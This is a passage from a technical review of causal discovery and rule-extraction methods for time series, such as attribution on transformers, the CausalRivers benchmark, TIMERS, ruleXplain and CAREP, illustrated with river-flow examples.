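Wang and colleagues drew the arrows by applying relevance propagation to a transformer and keeping the $k$ highest-scoring inputs for each series. In simulations, this method generally matched or beat older ones, including PCMCI, especially with long delays or many series. It produced more false arrows as the number of hidden variables grew, but accuracy improved considerably when they passed the transformer's graph to LPCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common drivers.

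### Three toy models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) asks whether attribution scores identify even the inputs a network uses. It defines a graph for the network itself, with an arrow from an input to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if its graph implies exactly the same conditional independences as the network's graph. ("DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never form a loop.)

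The paper derives two requirements from this definition. First, networks that agree on every input that can occur must get the same scores. Second, an input must score zero if the forecast doesn't depend on it given the others.

We can test these requirements on three small forecasters. Let $x_1$ be a river's level two hours before the forecast and $x_2$ its level one hour before, both measured from their average. The coefficients below are one choice that fits the gradients in the paper.

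| Model | Forecast | Relation between the inputs | Should $x_1$ get an arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_2=0.5x_1+\text{noise}$ | no |
| $f_2$ | $x_2+0.5x_1$ | $x_2=0.5x_1+\text{noise}$ | yes |
| $f_3$ | $x_2+0.5(x_2-0.5x_1)$ | $x_2=0.5x_1$ exactly | no |

The first two models show the effect of autocorrelation. Suppose a method scores $x_1$ by how much the average forecast changes when only $x_1$ is known. For $f_1$, the average forecast given $x_1$ is $0.5x_1$, so $x_1$ gets a nonzero score even though the model doesn't use it. If we change the second model to $x_2-x_1$, the average becomes $-0.5x_1$. The two scores are then equal in size, so no cutoff can separate the model that uses $x_1$ from the one that doesn't.

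In the third model, the term in brackets is zero for every input that can occur, so $f_3$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$. But $f_3$ simplifies to $1.5x_2-0.25x_1$, so its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is −0.25.

The paper tested eleven attribution methods. The table gives their scores for $x_1$, with failures marked.

| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0) |
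|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20, fail |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11, fail |
| ShapTime | 1.27, fail | 1.60 | 1.80, fail |
| TS-MULE | 0.01, fail | 0.40 | 0.20, fail |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25, fail |
| Integrated Gradients and its temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20, fail |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00, fail | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The last three methods replace an input with more plausible values, either from a learned model of the data or from a smoothed copy of the series. This avoids false arrows, but FIT and WinIT also miss the real arrow. Dynamask passes all three cases only because a score of 0.01 counts as an arrow, and the same score makes TS-MULE fail on $f_1$. With a cutoff of 0.05, TS-MULE would pass that case and Dynamask would fail on $f_2$.

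The theory also has problems. The paper states that both common versions of SHAP credit the unused input in $f_1$, but a version that varies the inputs independently gives it exactly zero, which agrees with the KernelSHAP result. The third case is also less clear than it appears in the table, because $x_2$ is exactly half of $x_1$ and each input therefore determines the other. By the paper's definition, the forecast then depends on neither input once the other is known, so the network's graph should have no arrows.

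The gradient correctly describes the formula for $f_3$, because changing $x_1$ alone does change the output. It is misleading only as a description of forecasts on inputs that can occur. Chen and colleagues drew the same distinction between being true to the model and true to the data.

The tests don't include CausalFormer's relevance rule, but we can apply it to $f_3$ by hand. The forecast equals $0.5x_1$, so $x_1$ has a relevance of $-0.25/0.5=-0.5$. CausalFormer sets negative scores to zero, so it would correctly draw no arrow. If the bracket had a coefficient of −0.5 instead, the formula would become $0.5x_2+0.25x_1$ and $x_1$ would get a score of +0.5, even though the forecasts on real inputs would be the same.

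The paper evaluates scores, not trees, but its requirement about unused inputs applies to both. A tree that tests $x_1$ to explain $f_1$ makes the same mistake as a score that credits $x_1$. High fidelity doesn't rule out this mistake, as the tree with the wrong pump delay showed.

A tree fitted only to real records can't distinguish $f_1$ from $f_3$, because their outputs on those records are identical. It therefore meets the paper's first requirement automatically, but whether it splits on $x_1$ or $x_2$ is arbitrary. If the researcher varies the two inputs independently, the tree can show that $f_3$ uses both, but the argument about impossible inputs then applies to the tree as it does to gradients.

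Even a DAG-faithful graph would have an arrow from the brook to the river if the network followed the brook.

### Tests on real rivers

For *CausalRivers*, Stein and colleagues collected water flow measurements taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The true graph follows from geography, since water at an upstream station later reaches the stations below it. The data have realistic difficulties, such as rain that affects many stations at once and delays between stations that change because a fuller river flows faster.

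The researchers tested methods on thousands of small groups of stations. The table gives average AUC for groups of five stations in eastern Germany. The researchers created a hidden common driver by removing a station where a river splits.

| Method | Random groups | Single chains | Hidden common driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from the smaller river to the larger | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Linear Granger method | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
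| PCMCI with a linear test | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| CDMI, which changes a deep network's inputs | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Transformer trained to output graphs | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The linear Granger method beat both deep-learning methods in all three columns. On chains, even the simple rule about river size, which ignores timing, beat them both. These scores are probably optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the true graph to choose the settings they reported.

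A network that outputs causal graphs improved a great deal after further training on Bavarian rivers with known graphs, and it then beat the best earlier result on half of the test sets in eastern Germany. A hydrologist could train a network this way only with a suitable collection of rivers whose graphs are already known.

Neural methods do better on simulated data, where Yi and colleagues found that they usually did best but could still fail badly. On Lorenz-96 data, hidden drivers affecting about half of all pairs of series reduced cMLP's AUC from 0.999 to 0.665. cLSTM's AUC fell only from 1.00 to 0.917, while PCMCI's fell from 0.778 to 0.613. Adding a trend and a seasonal cycle to one set of linear data reduced cMLP's AUC from 1.00 to 0.507, which is close to guessing, and cLSTM's to 0.640. This is a serious weakness for hydrologists because river flow is strongly seasonal.

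In *TCD-Arena*, Stein and colleagues ran about 30 million tests covering 33 ways data can violate a method's assumptions, and found that combining several methods could make the results more robust. CausalFormer wasn't tested in *CausalRivers* or in Yi and colleagues' comparison, so its performance under these conditions is unknown.

### Does attribution avoid the problems with rules?

Attribution has an advantage over a small surrogate tree when a network combines many inputs. In the pump example with three lags, a tree with one test matched almost all of the network's answers but left out two of the lags. If the network adds up the pump's three past states, a gradient of that sum would include all three. Attribution also avoids the risk of a greedy search choosing the wrong test, because there is no tree to fit.

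However, the choice of attribution method introduces a similar uncertainty. On the fMRI data, different ways of scoring causes gave F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.66, and someone still had to decide how many arrows to keep. CausalFormer also got more than half of the delays wrong on the fork data. Its scores don't measure the size of an effect, because each is a share of the forecast multiplied by a gradient.

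Nor does attribution correct a network that has learned the wrong causes, as Wang and colleagues' false arrows from hidden variables show.

Kong and colleagues therefore have a reason to prefer attribution for listing the inputs a network uses, but not for claiming that those inputs are causes. A tree can add information missing from the list, for example that rain matters only when the ground is already wet.

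## Methods that produce causal rules for time series

Several methods produce rules about time series that their authors call causal, or at least possibly causal. They are counterexamples to the strongest version of Kong and colleagues' claim, that rule-based methods can't produce such rules at all. But most of them learn from recorded data or a simulator, not from a trained network, and their authors give different grounds for calling the rules causal.

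### Predicting forwards and backwards

Karimi and Hamilton (2010), in *Generation and Interpretation of Temporal Decision Rules*, rely on the direction of time. Their method, TIMERS, flattens a window of records and uses C4.5 to find rules that predict one value in it. It repeats this with the predicted value at different positions in the window, so the rules can use earlier or later records. TIMERS then gives one of three verdicts:

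- **Instantaneous:** the best rules use only values from the same time step as the predicted value.
- **Possibly causal, or p-causal:** every condition comes from an earlier time step.
- **Acausal:** at least one condition comes from a later time step.

Karimi and Hamilton assume that an effect can't come before its cause. If later values seem to determine an earlier one, they suspect a hidden common cause whose effects are spread over time. When the accuracies are too close to separate statistically, TIMERS normally labels the relation acausal rather than p-causal, because p-causal is the stronger claim.

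TIMERS was tested on a simulated robot that moved at random on a board, and on hourly weather records from Louisiana. The table shows the best accuracy on test data for each kind of rule.

| Values the rules use | Robot's horizontal position | Soil temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Same time step | 20.4% | 23.7% |
| Earlier time steps only | 100% | 77.8% |
| At least one later time step | 58.1% | 76.5% |

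The verdict for the robot was p-causal. One rule was that if the robot was in column 1 and moved right, it is now in column 2. This rule is truly causal, since the move changes the robot's position.

The test classified soil temperature as acausal. The two highest accuracies were nearly equal, corresponding to 28 correct predictions out of 36 and 26 out of 34. But sunshine and warm air do heat the soil. Because soil temperature changes slowly, later readings also predict the current one, so autocorrelation can make this test miss a real cause.

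A hidden common cause can lead to the opposite mistake. In the brook example, if nobody records the rain, the brook's state one hour earlier predicts the river well, while its later states predict it no better than chance. TIMERS would call the relation p-causal, although the brook has no effect on the river, because it judges causation only by time order. Karimi and Hamilton say "possibly" because they recognize that this can happen.

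da Costa and Dasgupta (2021), in *Learning Temporal Causal Sequence Relationships from Real-Time Time-Series*, also grow decision trees from recorded series. They adapt the measure for choosing splits to uncertain timing, and write the resulting sequences in temporal logic.

### Comparing the hours before a failure

In *Causal and Interpretable Rules for Time Series Analysis*, Dhaou, Bertoncello and colleagues (2021) studied a fault in an oil refinery. A distillation column "floods" when rising vapour blocks the liquid flowing down, and the operators then need several hours to stabilise it. A random forest already predicted these events an hour ahead, but the operators wanted to know how it made its predictions and what to do when the alarm went off.

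The researchers adapted the case-crossover design from epidemiology. An epidemiologist studying car accidents, for example, compares what each driver was doing just before the accident with what the same driver was doing at an ordinary time. Fixed characteristics such as sex can't explain any difference, because both observations come from the same driver.

The refinery had recorded more than 800 variables every minute for four months. For each of 38 floodings, the researchers took the last four hours before it and another four-hour stretch from about ten hours earlier. In each stretch, they compared every variable's average in the first hour with its average in the last hour, and classed the percentage change as low, medium or high. An algorithm called Apriori, which finds frequent combinations, then searched for rules such as this one:

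- If variable 1 had a low change and variable 2 did not have a medium change, predict flooding.

About 98% of the stretches that met these conditions ended in flooding, compared with half of all stretches.

An operator can't tell from this rule what to do. The researchers measured the size of each change but not its direction, so the rule doesn't show whether variable 2 rose or fell. Variable 1 is a number computed from a physical model, which the refinery had previously used to detect flooding. Nobody can adjust it directly, and altering the number wouldn't affect the flooding itself. Variable 2, a recirculation flow, is a more plausible cause, and experts had already suspected it.

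The rules predicted well. Ten rules for flooding detected as many events as the random forest but gave more false alarms. After the researchers added rules for normal operation, the system detected 89% of floodings and correctly gave no alarm in 92% of normal stretches, compared with 87% and 84% for the forest. The difference in detection is one flooding, and the researchers chose this combination of rules after several trials on the same events.

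Dhaou and colleagues describe their approach as a Granger method. The case-crossover design controls for differences between columns or drivers, but not for a hidden variable that changes within ten hours, such as an unrecorded type of crude oil. Their rules describe the refinery's data, so they don't explain the random forest either.

### Hidden reasons for events

An event may have different causes on different occasions. Kuang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Latent Causal Rules*, therefore treat the rule behind each event as a hidden variable. They use a temporal point process, a model of the rate at which events occur:

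$$\lambda(t)=z_0b_0+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma_h z_h\phi_h(t).$$

One $z$ is 1 and the others are 0. If $z_0$ is 1, no rule explains the event, and it occurs at the base rate $b_0$. If $z_h$ is 1, the event is due to rule $h$, which has strength $\gamma_h$. The term $\phi_h(t)$ is 1 if the conditions of rule $h$ have been met before time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each rule is to explain each event and using these estimates to improve the rules and their strengths.

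In a typical rule, event Y follows if event 4 happens and then event 5. The rule gives an order but no delay.

Kuang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated sequences with one to four true rules and 10 to 30 candidate events. They report that it found almost all the true rules, but that working out which rule explained a particular event was harder. With 10 candidate events, the average similarity between the inferred rule and the true one (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.81 for one true rule to 0.49 for four. With 30 candidates, it fell from 0.80 to 0.43. The number of true rules affected this similarity much more than the number of irrelevant events did.

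The true rules had generated the simulated events, so recovering them meant recovering causes. Rules learned from hospital records aren't guaranteed to be causal. Kuang and colleagues used the method to look for reasons why urine output fell in 4,074 patients with sepsis. In one rule, heart rate became abnormal first, then blood urea, then the white blood cell count. Doctors or the medical literature supported the rules they present. But high urea and low urine output can both result from failing kidneys, so lowering the urea wouldn't necessarily restore urine output. As with TIMERS, the rules can be causal only if no hidden condition produces both the early signs and the later event.

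### Explanations from a causal graph

In *Causal Explanations Over Time*, Dhami and Kersting (2025) use a causal graph to answer questions about individual cases. An expert can supply the graph, or another algorithm can learn it. The method itself doesn't discover causes from the order of events.

Their example is a fictional patient called Hans. In the graph, age affects nutrition and health, nutrition affects health, and health affects mobility. To explain why Hans's mobility is below average, the method looks at each direct cause and compares it with the average:

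- If the cause's deviation would push mobility in the observed direction, the explanation uses "because".
- If it would push mobility the other way, the explanation uses "although".

Hans's health is below average and better health improves mobility, so his mobility is poor because of his poor health. The method then explains in the same way that his health is poor because of his high age, although his nutrition is good.

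The 2025 version adds time, so Hans's mobility at one step can also depend on his mobility at the previous step. The method follows the arrows back through earlier steps to a chosen depth and arranges the explanations in a tree. Dhami and Kersting demonstrated it on 10,000 simulated records of 50 steps each and on a grid game, where the explanations showed differences in how two agents played.

All the causal content comes from the graph, so a false arrow from the brook to the river would produce the false explanation that the river is high because the brook is high. Even a correct graph doesn't guarantee the right explanation. Suppose a dam releases water on a day with slightly more rain than average, and nobody records the release. The method would give rain as the cause of the high river, because it checks only whether the rain was above average and which way rain affects the river.

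In *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, a later paper with some of the same authors, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) also derive explanations directly from a causal model. They contrast these with explanations from language models, which they say are often fluent but unfaithful to the process that produced the data.

### ruleXplain and its simulator

Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2026), in *Causality by Abstraction*, do use a language model to write causal rules, but check them with a simulator. People can set a simulator's inputs to whatever they like, so every run is an intervention. Their method, ruleXplain, works as follows:

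1. Choose an output series to explain, called the baseline.
2. Search for 20 different input histories that make the simulator produce nearly the same output.
3. Group similar histories into clusters and keep one from each.
4. Give these examples to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and ask it for rules.
5. Ask GPT-4.1 to write a new input history that follows the rules, and run it through the simulator.
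6. If the output is too far from the baseline, show GPT-4.1 the difference, have it revise the rules, and return to step 5.

The search in step 2 minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(Y_t-Y^{\text{base}}_t\big)^2-\lambda D.$$

The first term is small when the simulated output $Y$ is close to the baseline over all $T$ time steps. $D$ measures how much the new input history differs from those already found, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

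The rules have the form

$$\square_{[t_1,t_2]}\big(\text{trend of }X_1\wedge\text{trend of }X_2\big)\rightarrow\lozenge_{[t_3,t_4]}\,\text{phase of }Y.$$

The square and the diamond are the temporal-logic operators "globally" and "eventually", so the rule means that if both input trends hold throughout the first interval, the output will show a certain phase at some point in the second. GPT-4.1 has to choose from seven trends, such as "slow rise", and five phases, such as "decline". The prompt leaves out the variables' real names, which makes it harder for the model to use prior knowledge of the subject, but it includes the information that the inputs affect the output, whether the relation is direct or inverse, and that there may be a delay.

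Biswas and colleagues tested ruleXplain on two simulators. PySIRTEM models an epidemic. Its inputs were the testing rates for people with and without symptoms, and the baseline was daily infections over 100 days in spring 2020. EnergyPlus models the energy use of buildings. Its inputs were outdoor temperature and sunlight, and the baseline was a supermarket's electricity use over 100 hours in January 1997.

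ruleXplain produced six rules for the epidemic:

| Input days | Testing of people with symptoms | Testing of people without symptoms | Output days | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | low | slow rise | 15–29 | initial growth |
| 14–28 | moderate | slow rise | 29–43 | peak formation |
| 28–42 | sharp spike | low | 43–57 | post-peak |
| 42–56 | dip, then rise | low | 57–71 | decline |
| 56–70 | slow rise | high and stable | 71–85 | resurgence |
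| 70–100 | moderate | slow rise | 85–100 | peak formation |

In the first five rules, the output interval starts one day after the input interval ends; in the last rule, the two intervals overlap. Even with the one-day gap, the delay between a day's testing and its effect on infections could be anything from 1 to 29 days under the first rule.

In each of the 13 rules for the supermarket, the output interval starts at the same hour as the input interval and ends earlier, so there is no delay between condition and outcome. One rule uses the weather from hours 0 to 9 to explain a decline in electricity use somewhere in hours 0 to 8, so part of the condition comes after the effect. By Karimi and Hamilton's definition, such a rule can't be p-causal. The 13 rules also contain only five distinct combinations of conditions and outcome. For example, "low temperature and low sunlight lead to a decline"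 appears five times, for different hours.

To test whether the rules contained useful information, Biswas and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write inputs that would reproduce the baseline, with and without the rules. The simulated outputs were much closer to the baseline when GPT-4.1 had the rules. The epidemic rules also worked reasonably well for two new infection curves. Deliberately falsified rules gave much worse results, which is the best evidence for the method because it shows that the content of the rules matters, not just their format. The researchers plot the errors without stating their values, so it is hard to judge how large the improvements were.

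These tests don't show that each rule identifies a cause of its phase. Even without any rules, the peaks and declines came at about the right times. Biswas and colleagues suspect that this timing depends on fixed properties of the simulated system, such as the infection rate. If so, testing might change the number of infections but not when growth begins, and the phase that the first rule attributes to testing would have happened anyway. Running the simulator with very different testing in the first two weeks would show whether growth still starts around day 15.

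The choice of examples in step 2 makes this problem worse, because all the inputs lead to nearly the same output. Suppose 20 rain histories produce the same flood in a river simulator, and a sluice gate is open in every one. The gate may be essential or irrelevant, and only a run with the gate closed could show which. The revision loop produces some different outputs, but only when GPT-4.1 fails to match the baseline.

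Biswas and colleagues don't aim to recover the simulator's true rules, and they don't compare ruleXplain with other rule learners. During revision, they added some constraints by hand, such as requiring that the inputs not oscillate. The temporal operators let ruleXplain's rules include a delay, but any evidence for causation comes from running the simulator. That evidence applies to a real epidemic only as far as the simulator is accurate.

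### Rules from trained forecasting networks

There appears to be no published method that extracts rules from an ordinary trained forecasting network and shows that the rules' conditions are causes outside the network. Some methods extract rules from forecasting models but don't test whether the rules are causal.

*LIMREF* (Rajapaksha and Bergmeir, 2022) explains forecasts of household electricity use. For each household, it finds similar households, creates varied copies of their records and runs the forecasting model on all of them. It then searches for rules that connect features such as average temperature with high or low forecasts. Some of these rules describe conditions that would change the forecast. Rajapaksha and Bergmeir present them as advice that customers can act on, but a change that lowers the forecast may not lower the household's consumption. They tested LIMREF on a statistical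 regression model, although it would also work on a network because it needs only the model's forecasts.

*A new approach based on association rules to add explainability* (2023) also extracts rules with numerical conditions from forecasting models. *A New Metric Based on Association Rules to Assess Feature-Attribution Explainability Techniques* (Troncoso-García, Martínez-Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, RULEx, to deep networks and compares it with SHAP and LIME. Association rules record which values tend to occur together, so they don't separate causes from other correlated variables.

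The method closest to a counterexample is CAREP, by Math, Lorenz and Lienhart (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic rule discovery*. Cars record trouble codes, and engineers define serious faults by formulas such as "code 1 and code 2, but not code 3". CAREP tries to recover these formulas using two trained transformers, one that predicts the next code and one that predicts faults. It uses their probabilities to test whether a code still changes the predicted chance of a fault once the earlier codes are known. It also checks whether the code raises or lowers that chance, and which codes tend to occur together. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then turns this information into a formula.

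Math and colleagues hid 20 of 474 known formulas and asked CAREP to recover them. In its first answers, 78% of the codes were correct, compared with 25% when Claude worked without the causal information. But CAREP found only 47% of the codes in the true formulas.

These results show that a trained network can help find correct rules, but the problem is easier than finding the causes of a river flood. The engineers had defined each fault in terms of the codes, so a correct formula had to exist. The formulas also do not express order or delay. Math and colleagues compared them with the engineers' definitions, not with the transformers' behaviour.

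ruleXplain could also be applied to a forecasting network, because it only needs a system that turns inputs into outputs. Biswas and colleagues didn't try this. Each run would then test the network and not the river, so the revision loop couldn't correct a network that followed the brook.
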